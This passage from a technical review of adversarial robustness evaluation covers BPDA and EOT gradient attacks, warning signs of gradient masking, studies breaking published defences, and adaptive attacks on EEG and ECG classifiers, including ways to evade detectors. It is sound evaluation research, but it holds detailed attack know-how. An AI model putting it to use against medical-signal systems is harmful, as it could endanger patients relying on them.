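However, rounding hardly weakens the perturbation. The linear classifier from the first section has 22,000 weights of ±0.01, and each input is perturbed by 0.05. If the samples are spread evenly within the rounding intervals, about half of them cross into the next interval and shift by 0.1, while the rest don't shift. On average, the score moves by 11,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 11, the same as without rounding.

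BPDA exploits this. For a cleaning step $g$ with $g(X)\approx X$, it uses

$$\nabla_X\,\mathcal L\big(f(g(X)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u\,\mathcal L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(X)} .$$

As an algorithm:

1. Run the real defence forwards on the current input $X'$, including the cleaning step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at the cleaned signal $g(X')$.
3. Carry this gradient back through a differentiable stand-in for $g$. If the stand-in is the identity function, the gradient stays as it is.
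4. Take a PGD step on $X'$, project it back into the budget and return to step 1.

The attack uses the stand-in only in step 3. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective on one defence and ineffective on another. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

The stand-in can also imitate the component more closely. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass. For a network with this encoding but no adversarial training, the defenders' attack had reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 0%, and to 1% at half that ε.

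Many preprocessing steps need no differentiable approximation. A band-pass filter is linear, and so is Euclidean alignment once its matrix is fixed, so an evaluator can and should differentiate both exactly.

### EOT: averaging over random choices

For a defence with random choices $r$, the attacker wants a perturbation that works on average. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of $k$ draws estimates it:

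$$\nabla_X\,\mathbb E_r\big[\mathcal L(f_r(X),y)\big]=\mathbb E_r\big[\nabla_X\mathcal L(f_r(X),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_X\mathcal L\big(f_{r_j}(X),y\big).$$

As an algorithm:

1. At the current input, draw $k$ random settings of the defence.
2. Compute the gradient under each setting and average them.
3. Take a PGD step, project, and repeat with new draws.
4. Test the finished input on fresh draws that the attack has not used.

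Averaging the gradient over more random draws makes its sign more likely to be right. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed over the random choices, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the right sign 63% of the time, the mean of ten draws 85%, and the mean of forty draws 98%. Taking many small PGD steps with fresh draws also averages out some of the noise, but not always enough.

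One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined randomly resized and zero-padded each image. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The attacker in these tests knows the distribution of the random choices but can't predict the draws.

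Attacking a defence that is both random and non-differentiable requires both techniques. BPDA approximates the gradient for each random draw, and EOT averages those gradients. The table shows the results for four of the defences, each tested on its own dataset and at its own budget.

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy in the defenders' test (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 80 | 30 |
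| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8 | 0 |
| Randomised image repair | BPDA and EOT | over 60 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, cleaning with a generative model | BPDA | 46 | 9 |

The thermometer encoding in the first row made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget. The network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack.

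### Warning signs of gradient masking

Some results are impossible if the attack is working properly, and a reader can often spot them in the published tables. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- **One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.** PGD can do everything that FGSM can. If FGSM finds more errors, PGD has probably become stuck.
- **Black-box or transfer attacks beat white-box attacks.** Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded model to 67%, while the defenders' white-box attack left 80%. An attacker with full access could have used the transferred examples too.
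- **An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.**
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.**

Less formal signs can also point to a faulty attack. On one detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss, although the two normally differ by only a few points. The code had left out PGD's sign function, so the step size depended on the size of the gradient, which can be tiny under cross-entropy. Another sign is an adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence.

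The absence of these signs is weak evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, and some defences whose results looked normal have failed completely under a better attack.

### The 2019 checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned experience of this kind into a checklist. Each item was included because it would have revealed an error in at least one published evaluation. Doubling the number of steps, plotting accuracy against budget and scoring each input separately are among the items familiar from standard attacks. Others concern the defence itself.

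The attacker should know how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system may keep a key secret but not its design. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers on each run meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing expected and actual outputs.

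Evaluators should test the components of a complicated defence separately. If the defence is random, they should first fix the random choices and check that the attack succeeds, then restore the randomness gradually. If it contains a non-differentiable step, they should add that step to an undefended model and attack the combination. Failure in either test suggests that the attack is broken. Evaluators should also try any newly invented attack on models known to be weak, since it is easy to design an attack that never works.

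The attack used in testing should differ from the one used in training, because the network may have learned to resist only that one. Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the final label. If these find errors that the white-box attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Defences that use randomness can also defeat current gradient-free attacks, so resisting them is only weak evidence that such a defence works.

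Evaluating a detector also requires measuring how many clean inputs it rejects at each threshold. Otherwise, it could appear robust by rejecting almost everything.

Publishing the code and the trained weights matters because rebuilding a defence can take much longer than attacking it. In the 2018 study, it took five times as long. Carlini and colleagues call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, because some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass every item, and a useless defence could.

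### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers testing against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed the results.

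Existing techniques were enough to break these defences. The original attacks had mostly failed because of how the designers had set them up. For instance, an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks had kept 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01 under the original attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps instead of ten lowered it to 10%. Three restarts and then a different type of attack brought it to zero.

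Other evaluations used a poor loss function. Tramèr and colleagues ask for a loss that is *consistent*, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. One defence used a separate detector for each class, and its designers attacked it by trying to raise the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But an attacker has to satisfy the detector for the class that the classifier predicts, so raising any other score wastes part of the budget. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, a loss aimed at one wrong class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, although Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to survive.

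#### A detector that adds noise

In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that relies on adversarial examples being fragile. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and checks how much the predicted class $y$ loses of its lead over each other class $i$. With $z_i$ as the raw score for class $i$, the test quantity is

$$D_i(X)=\big[z_y(X)-z_i(X)\big]-\mathbb E_\eta\big[z_y(X+\eta)-z_i(X+\eta)\big].$$

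The detector rejects the input if $D_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class. An ordinary image might have a lead of 5 that falls to 4.5 with noise, so $D_i$ = 0.5. An adversarial image from PGD might have a lead of 30 that falls to 10, so $D_i$ = 20, which is easy to detect.

Roth and colleagues tested PGD, a second attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and PGD with EOT over the noise. The last attack is adaptive, yet the detector still caught most of the adversarial images, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% at ε = 8/255.

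These attacks are flawed because none of them is designed to produce an image with ordinary confidence. PGD maximises confidence in the wrong class, so the first bracket becomes abnormally large. The smallest successful perturbation ends just across the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, so the second bracket becomes strongly negative. With EOT, the wrong label survives the noise, but PGD still makes the first bracket too large.

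Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image $X_t$ from another class and used PGD to copy its raw scores:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|z(X+\delta)-z(X_t)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Applying EOT to the new objective reduced that to zero, although the detector still raised some false alarms on clean images. The designers had also used EOT, but with the wrong objective.

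#### A detector for speech

The second case is the only one of the thirteen that involves a signal over time. A speech recogniser transcribes a whole recording, and the detector transcribes the first part again separately. For normal speech, the result should match the beginning of the full transcript. An adversarial perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on the first part alone, in which case the two transcripts disagree. In the hardest version, the detector chooses the cut-off point at random, between 20% and 80% of the way through the recording.

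The designers tried three adaptive attacks. One looked almost right, since it aimed to make the full recording transcribe as a target sentence and the first part transcribe as the beginning of that sentence. It still failed on some recordings even with no limit on the perturbation, which is one of the warning signs above. Tramèr and colleagues could not confirm the cause because the designers had not released the attack code, but were confident that there was an error.

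Their own version differs little in its formulation. Let $t$ be the target sentence and $l$ the number of characters that the recogniser currently produces for the first part of the recording. The attack pushes the full recording towards $t$ and the first part towards the first $l$ characters of $t$. It uses $t$ for both because the full recording's output keeps changing during the attack, and pushing the first part towards that output would make the two goals conflict. To deal with the random cut-off, the attack had to succeed at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, and it then also worked at the points in between.

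The attack produced the target sentence and passed the detector every time. Adding the detector raised the median perturbation by about 12%, from 41 units for the recogniser alone to 46, on a scale of 65,536. A detector that compares different time windows of an EEG trial would need the same kind of test.

### Can software adapt the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. They also point to AutoAttack, which had been run on four of the same defences and only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely.

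Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, accept that people must invent the techniques but let software choose and combine them. Their program has three sets of building blocks: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. It works in four stages:

1. It removes components of the defended network one at a time, or gives them a BPDA stand-in, and keeps the version on which a default attack does best.
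2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 inputs, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of inputs and repeats until one combination remains.
3. It sets aside the inputs that this attack broke and searches for a second attack on the rest, then for a third.
4. It checks every adversarial example on the original network with the defence intact.

Yao and colleagues ran the program on 24 defended models. On ten of them, it found adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the inputs than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack and usually faster. For five leading models based on adversarial training, the results differed by less than 0.1 points. The program's advantage was largest on defences with unusual components, which most need an adaptive attack.

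Yao and colleagues compared the search with attacks designed by people on three defences. The table gives the remaining robust accuracy in per cent. The first defence rejects inputs on which the network is not confident. The second, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so that the gradients change abruptly. The third tests how an input responds to noise and how many attack steps are needed to change its label.

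| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based rejection | 77.6 | 39.5 with three attacks, 26.9 with eight | 31.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 5.4 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Noise and step-count detector | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0 |

For the second row, Yao and colleagues removed the technique behind the known hand-made attack from the program, to see whether it could find a different attack. It found one nearly as good. On the first defence, the longer search beat the best published attack.

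The result also depends on how much computing time the search is given. On a k-Winners-Take-All network with adversarial training, at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 64.9% under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the standard search. When Yao and colleagues allowed slower attacks, up to 30 seconds per input, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The first two results agreed closely, but both overestimated robustness by more than 45 points.

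*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a different program with a confusingly similar name. This program adapts where the attack starts and how it divides its steps among images. During the first restart, it records which starting directions, measured in the network's output scores, led to successful attacks, and it favours similar directions in later restarts. At each restart it also drops the images with the lowest loss, which are probably the hardest to attack, and uses the saved steps on the rest.

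Liu and colleagues tested nearly 50 defended models and report lower robust accuracy than existing methods in all cases, with about a tenth of the steps. The hard images that the program drops count as correctly classified, so the reported accuracy is still an upper bound. The program does not analyse the defence's components. It cannot replace a non-differentiable component or target a detector, so it counts here as an efficient standard attack rather than an adaptive one.

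Yao and colleagues show that software can take over much of the trial and error, though they say their set of building blocks is incomplete. Tramèr and colleagues are right that no fixed program can cover every future defence. For an EEG defence made of familiar parts, an automated search would be a sensible step between AutoAttack and an attack designed by hand.

### Input cleaning and the choice of gradient

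The choice of gradient affects the result most when a defence cleans its input, because the attacker's input passes through the cleaning step before it reaches the classifier. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by assuming it has a simple underlying structure. Its designers attacked it using BPDA, with the identity as the stand-in, and several random restarts, but they did not average the gradient over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack and then added EOT with 40 draws per step. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255.

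| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA | 35 | 50 |
| PGD with BPDA and EOT | 15 | 32 |

Adversarial training without ME-Net keeps more than 40% accuracy on the same type of network. The cleaning step seemed to add robustness under the weaker attack, but under the stronger one, combining it with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the network suffered because its training also used the weaker attack.

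They also removed the cleaning step and attacked the classifier alone. Its accuracy did not fall below 10%, even though it had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made the network slightly robust. This robustness may explain most of the accuracy that remained under the best attack, which without this test would have been credited to the cleaning step.

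The best stand-in for a cleaning step in BPDA depends on the step. Yao and colleagues compared the identity function with two small networks trained to imitate the step. Against thermometer encoding, 50 steps of Auto-PGD left 18.5% accuracy with the identity, 8.9% with a single convolutional layer and 3.7% with two layers separated by a non-linearity. On a model with JPEG compression, the identity worked best, leaving 84.0% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the one-layer network and 86.2% for the two-layer network. Yao and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted to limited data.

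All three figures for the JPEG model are far too high. Its defence also included a component that distorts the output scores, and refining the stand-in for JPEG does not address that component. AutoAttack, extended with BPDA, left 15.3% accuracy. The automated search left 5.2%, mainly because it removed the score-distorting component from the network used to compute the attack.

Sometimes a defence's exact gradient is available but nobody has used it. One of the thirteen defences compresses an image to its strongest frequency components and rebuilds it to protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. Its designers computed adversarial examples on the bare classifier and showed that the cleaning step repaired them. Every operation in that step is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the whole system. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels,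 compared with 15 for an undefended model. Frequency-based cleaning is an obvious idea for EEG, and computing attacks only on the bare classifier would be just as uninformative there.

Defense-GAN was the only masking defence in the 2018 study that partly withstood attack. Before classifying an image of a handwritten digit, it replaces the image with a nearby output of a generative network. Athalye and colleagues first reparameterised the problem and found adversarial examples among the network's own outputs, which a perfect cleaning step would leave unchanged. The real cleaning step finds the closest output only approximately, and it changed these examples enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images and reduced accuracy to 55%.

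The protection behind that 55% came from errors in the search. The idea behind the defence gives 0% accuracy under the first attack, so a version of Defense-GAN with a more accurate search could be easier to break.

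## Adaptive tests of the defences proposed for EEG and ECG

Many defences for EEG and for the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, come from work on images. The adaptive attacks from that work can also be used on EEG and ECG, but they need changes. For example, attacking a detector requires a different loss function, and attacking a defence with an alignment step requires a different gradient.

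### Detecting adversarial EEG

In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chen and Wu tested three detectors from computer vision, all of which use the output of the network's last layer:

- Bayesian uncertainty runs a trial through the network many times with dropout, which switches off random units, and measures how much the output varies.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances from a trial to its nearest neighbours in a batch. The score is high when most of these distances are almost as large as the largest one.
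- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the output lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the training data.

Chen and Wu tested EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on motor-imagery trials from nine people and responses to good or bad feedback from 16 people. They ran FGSM, 30-step PGD, FGSM computed on a surrogate model, and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. All four attacks were limited to ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm on standardised signals. The white-box attacks reduced accuracy to below 1%.

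The table shows AUC in per cent. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial trial than to a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Each range covers both datasets and all three classifiers.

| Attack | Bayesian uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.0–99.7 | 77.3–96.5 | 63.7–93.6 |
| PGD | 65.8–99.8 | 55.5–96.9 | 71.0–96.9 |
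| CW | 55.8–77.5 | 71.7–91.0 | 69.4–92.0 |
| FGSM from a surrogate | 46.0–71.5 | 57.3–86.6 | 48.5–80.7 |

The low scores in the last row are partly due to the choice of trials. For the surrogate attack, the test included perturbations that had failed to fool the classifier, and these may be harder to tell from clean trials.

Chen and Wu conclude that a model does not need to fully withstand strong white-box attacks, because a detector can easily recognise them. However, all four attacks targeted only the classifier. The results suggest that an attacker who took the detector into account would do better.

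Chen and Wu also trained the detectors on FGSM examples and tested them on CW examples. On the feedback data, the AUC of the uncertainty detector fell to between 22.5% and 30.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on CW examples, it had reached between 70.4% and 77.5%. For each classifier, the two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if training on FGSM examples had reversed the detector's ranking of the trials. FGSM examples therefore seem to lie on one side of clean trials on the uncertainty scale, and CW examples on the other.

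The CW attack has a confidence setting that controls how far past the decision boundary the perturbed trial must go. An attacker could adjust this setting until the uncertainty looked normal.

The CW perturbations were also small. FGSM moves each of the 5,632 entries of an imagery trial by 0.1, for a Euclidean norm of 7.5. For EEGNet, the CW perturbations had a norm of 0.39, or about 0.005 per entry. Changing the label took very little of the perturbation budget, so the attacker could use most of it to deceive the detector.

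### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Let $s(X)$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker needs a wrong label and no alarm, so a suitable objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min\Big\{\max_{i\ne y}z_i(X+\delta)-z_y(X+\delta),\ \ \lambda\big[\tau-s(X+\delta)\big]\Big\},$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$ and $\lambda$ is a positive number that puts the two terms on a similar scale. The objective is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Adding the two terms would not guarantee this. If the classifier term is 5 and the detector term is −2, the sum is 3 even though the detector has raised an alarm. The minimum is −2, and the next gradient step works on the detector.

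The gradient of $s$ depends on the detector:

- For Bayesian uncertainty, the attacker averages over many dropout patterns, as in EOT.
- For LID, the attacker holds the set of neighbours fixed during each step and then finds them again. The score also depends on the other trials in the batch, so the attack should average over several batches.
- The Mahalanobis score is differentiable, but the detector first shifts the trial slightly along the sign of a gradient. BPDA can treat this shift as the identity in the backward pass.

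An attacker can also alter a trial so that its last-layer output matches that of a clean trial from another class, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched raw scores to fool the noise-based image detector. If the match is close enough, the LID and Mahalanobis detectors cannot distinguish the two trials. To evade a detector based on Bayesian uncertainty, the outputs have to match across dropout patterns.

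Chen and Wu ran neither attack. They cite an image study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, the most robust of which was based on kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

Some defences combine a detector with a hardened classifier. *SAFE* reports that one such combination, by Gunawardena and colleagues, is more robust against black-box attacks. Attacking it with the joint objective would be a harder test. Because AUC does not show what share of trials get a wrong label without an alarm, the evaluation should report that figure at a threshold that rejects, say, 5% of clean trials.

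### Attacking through Euclidean alignment

ABAT, the alignment-based defence, trains on perturbations added after alignment. An attacker who can alter the signal before alignment has to compute the gradient through the alignment matrix.

The gradient through the alignment step is easy to compute if the alignment matrix $\bar R^{-1/2}$ comes from earlier calibration trials and stays fixed. The gradient with respect to the unaligned trial is then $\bar R^{-1/2}G$, where $G$ is the gradient with respect to the aligned trial. Wu plotted this matrix for five people and found a clear diagonal pattern, which means that each aligned channel comes mostly from the corresponding original channel. An attack that ignored the matrix would therefore get the signs of many gradient entries right, but computing the exact gradient takes only one extra matrix multiplication.

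Alignment can greatly enlarge a perturbation. Suppose each of 22 channels has a standard deviation of 1, but the channels nearly cancel in one weighted sum, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The weights are equal in size, and their squares add up to 1. A perturbation of 0.05 per channel, with signs matching the weights, shifts this sum by 0.05 × √22 ≈ 0.23. Alignment rescales the independent directions in the signal to equal power. If this sum is one of those directions, alignment multiplies it by ten relative to a direction with a standard deviation of 1, so the perturbation becomes 2.3 on a scale where the brain signal has a standard deviation of 1.

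Some systems estimate the matrix from the test trials, so perturbing those trials also changes the matrix. In the same example, if the perturbation and the signal are uncorrelated, perturbing every trial in this way raises the average power of the weighted sum from 0.01 to 0.065. The new matrix scales the perturbation down to 0.92 but also scales the brain signal down to 0.39. An attack that treats the matrix as fixed does not account for this effect.

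The full gradient has two terms. Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss summed over all $N$ trials and $G_n$ its gradient with respect to aligned trial $n$. Then

$$\nabla_{X_n}\mathcal L=\bar R^{-1/2}G_n+\frac{2}{N}\,S\,X_n,$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how the loss responds to changes in $\bar R$. With the eigenvectors of $\bar R$ as the columns of $Q$, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$S=Q\big(K\circ Q^{\top}MQ\big)Q^{\top},\qquad M=\frac12\sum_{m=1}^{N}\big(G_mX_m^{\top}+X_mG_m^{\top}\big),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{-1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}\,\big(\sqrt{\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\lambda_j}\big)},$$

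where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If the attacker wants errors on only one trial, $M$ has a single term, so the second part of the gradient shrinks as $1/N$ and hardly matters in a long session. If the attacker wants errors on all trials, $M$ grows with $N$ and the second part stays important.

As an algorithm:

1. Compute $\bar R$ from the trials as currently perturbed, and align them.
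2. Run the classifier on the aligned trials and compute each $G_n$.
3. Add the two terms of the gradient, take a PGD step on every trial and project each back into its budget.
4. Repeat, then test the finished trials on the real system, which computes its own matrix.

The formula for $K$ avoids a numerical problem. Software that differentiates through the eigenvectors usually divides by differences between eigenvalues, so it can return meaningless gradients when two eigenvalues are almost equal. The attack would then fail even though the defence was no stronger.

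A related problem arises when the system subtracts the average of all channels before alignment, which slightly improved average accuracy in Wu's tests. The channels then add up to zero, so $\bar R$ has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse square root unless the software corrects for this, for example by adding a small constant. If the constant is very small, alignment would greatly amplify any signal added equally to every channel after the subtraction. An evaluator should check how the code handles the zero eigenvalue.

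When trials share a matrix, the result for one trial depends on what the attacker does to the others. Anyone reporting a robustness score therefore has to specify whether the attacker controls one trial or the whole session. The same applies to SAFE, because its batch normalisation uses statistics from the current test batch.

### ECG-ATK-GAN

*ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) trained a generative adversarial network to classify heartbeats. The generator produces synthetic ECG signals, and the discriminator predicts whether a signal is real, whether it was altered by an attack and what type of heartbeat it shows. The training data include clean signals and signals altered by standard attacks.

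The method uses its discriminator to classify signals without cleaning them first, despite its name. The discriminator's convolutions, normalisation layers and activation functions all have usable gradients, so an adaptive test can use exact gradients and does not need BPDA. If the system rejects signals it classifies as attacked, the attacker should use the joint objective.

Hossain and colleagues report results for six attacks, two of which (the boundary attack and HopSkipJump) use only the predicted label. The table shows the results on the MIT-BIH arrhythmia dataset, which has four types of heartbeat here. The last column gives the share of heartbeats that the network classified correctly, calculated from the reported sensitivity for each type.

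| Attack | Reported accuracy (%) | Heartbeats classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98 |
| FGSM | 98.7 | 97 |
| Basic iterative method | 98.1 | 96 |
| PGD | 98.4 | 96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.8 | 97 |
| Boundary attack | 93.0 | 86 |
| HopSkipJump | 71.9 | 44 |

The two columns differ because the reported accuracy appears to average four yes-or-no decisions, one for each type of heartbeat. A misclassified heartbeat counts as wrong in only two of the four. Under the HopSkipJump attack, the network correctly classified 44.8% of the normal heartbeats, which make up 91% of the test set. Even if it had classified all the remaining heartbeats correctly, its overall accuracy could not have exceeded 50%.

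The boundary attack did more damage than PGD, although the paper gives ε = 0.01 for both. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, but it could also mean that the PGD attack was faulty. It may also have a harmless explanation: ε can mean a step size in a boundary attack, so the two values may not be comparable. The paper gives no budget for HopSkipJump. Hossain and colleagues attribute the poor result against that attack to heavy noise in the attacked signals, so its perturbations may have been much larger.

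It is also unclear which model the attacks targeted. Hossain and colleagues describe creating the attacked training and test signals before training on the combined data. If they did not recompute the test attacks after training, they tested the finished network on perturbations computed for an earlier version.

Results on a second dataset, PTB, support this suspicion. An older network that Hossain and colleagues trained for comparison scored 79.8% on clean signals and 84.1% under both FGSM and PGD. A working attack could not have raised a single model's score on the same signals. However, the figures may come from different models, since the PTB training set had separate attacked signals for each attack.

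A convincing test would freeze the finished discriminator, run PGD on its heartbeat output with several restarts, and score all the attacks jointly.

### CPR and the waves of the heartbeat

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025), short for causal physiological representation learning, tries to separate the heartbeat from the background. It uses a mask that marks the main waves of a heartbeat (the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave). One encoder learns the features inside the mask for diagnosis, and another learns the background. During training, the method swaps backgrounds between recordings and requires the diagnostic features to stay the same.

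Jia and Liao tested it with smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP), a variant of PGD that smooths the changes to make them look like natural ECG. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, on the PTB-XL dataset.

| Method | Clean | Under SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the signal | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoiser | 0.801 | 0.384 |
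| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training was clearly the most robust defence, and its score on clean data was almost the same as CPR's. Jia and Liao call it an "oracle", presumably because the model was trained on the attack used in the test, and they argue that such training takes too much computing time.

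CPR matches randomised smoothing only in F1 score under one attack, but they also describe it as matching randomised smoothing's certified robustness. Randomised smoothing averages predictions over noisy copies of the input and can come with a mathematical guarantee for each prediction, which CPR's F1 score does not provide.

The paper includes a proof that the diagnostic encoder ignores changes outside the mask. Even if the proof holds, an attacker can put the whole perturbation inside the mask, on the waves themselves. The proof also does not justify its assumption that the masked loss has zero gradient with respect to the encoder's background weights, because the mask applies to the reconstructed output, while these weights act on the input.

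The proof also assumes weight decay, which penalises large weights and is supposed to push the background weights to zero. But if a background sample always has the same value as a sample inside the mask, weight decay would divide the weight equally between the two, because the penalty is smaller for two half-size weights than for one full-size weight. The encoder would then respond to the background.

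An ablation study raises further doubts about the mask. Adding only the mask to an ordinary network gave an F1 score of 0.533 under attack, compared with 0.532 for the undefended network in the main comparison. CPR without the consistency requirement scored 0.273, so most of the benefit seems to come from parts of the method other than the mask.

Jia and Liao do not report the number of steps or the budget of the attack in their main comparison, or which model they computed it on. An adaptive test would use exact gradients through the diagnostic encoder and the classifier, and allow changes inside the waves. If the system also has to find the waves in each incoming signal, the attacker can recompute the mask in the forward pass and keep it fixed in the backward pass, as in BPDA. For a fair comparison, the attack on randomised smoothing should average gradients over the noise.

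### Regularisation and distillation for ECG

Defences that act only during training are easier to test, because the finished model is an ordinary network. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network with ReLU activations is linear in a small region around each signal. There the score of the true class is $z_y=w_y^{\top}x+b_y$, and a perturbation of maximum norm $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $\epsilon\|w_y\|_1$. The method penalises this change relative to the score itself:

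$$R=\frac{\epsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|},\qquad \text{added to the loss as }\ \beta\log(1+R),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A further margin term pushes the scores of the true class and the other classes apart.

Ma and Liang ran 100-step PGD and SAP attacks directly on every trained model. On MIT-BIH, where signal amplitudes were at most 1, the regularised convolutional network kept more than 71% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. On CPSC2018, they compared defences using an overall score that combines clean accuracy with average accuracy across noise levels. Their method scored 79.7%, adversarial training 78.7%, and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large gradients, 78.6%. With 450 test recordings, these differences are practically negligible.

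This is a fairly strong standard test. The training loss pulls the true class's raw score towards 1 and the others towards 0, so with five classes the true class gets a probability of about 40%. Cross-entropy gradients are therefore unlikely to vanish through overconfidence. However, the penalty only controls the slope around the training signals, and the network could become much steeper a short distance away. An adaptive test would start the search from many points near the edge of the budget and use the margin loss.

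It would also need smaller steps on CPSC2018, where the most important noise levels go up to 0.01. The paper's default step size is also 0.01. If Ma and Liang kept that default for this dataset, a single step could use the whole budget, and the attack could not make fine adjustments.

Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined adversarial training with defensive distillation in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*. In defensive distillation, one network learns from the labels, and a second network of the same design then learns from the probabilities the first one outputs. Their method adds SAP examples to the training of both networks.

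Shao and colleagues attacked each defence with perturbations transferred from an undefended network and with perturbations computed directly on the defended network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, on single-lead recordings from the PhysioNet 2017 challenge.

| Defence | SAP, transferred | SAP, direct | PGD, direct | Boundary attack, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
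| None | not applicable | 42.6 | 39.1 | not applicable |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 89.8 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 88.8 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 88.2 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 90.1 |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 91.4 |

The direct attack removed all the apparent benefit of Jacobian regularisation, although the method had made networks considerably more robust in Ma and Liang's tests. Ma and Liang tuned the regularisation strength for each dataset, whereas Shao and colleagues took the value from an earlier study, so the comparison may be unfair to the method.

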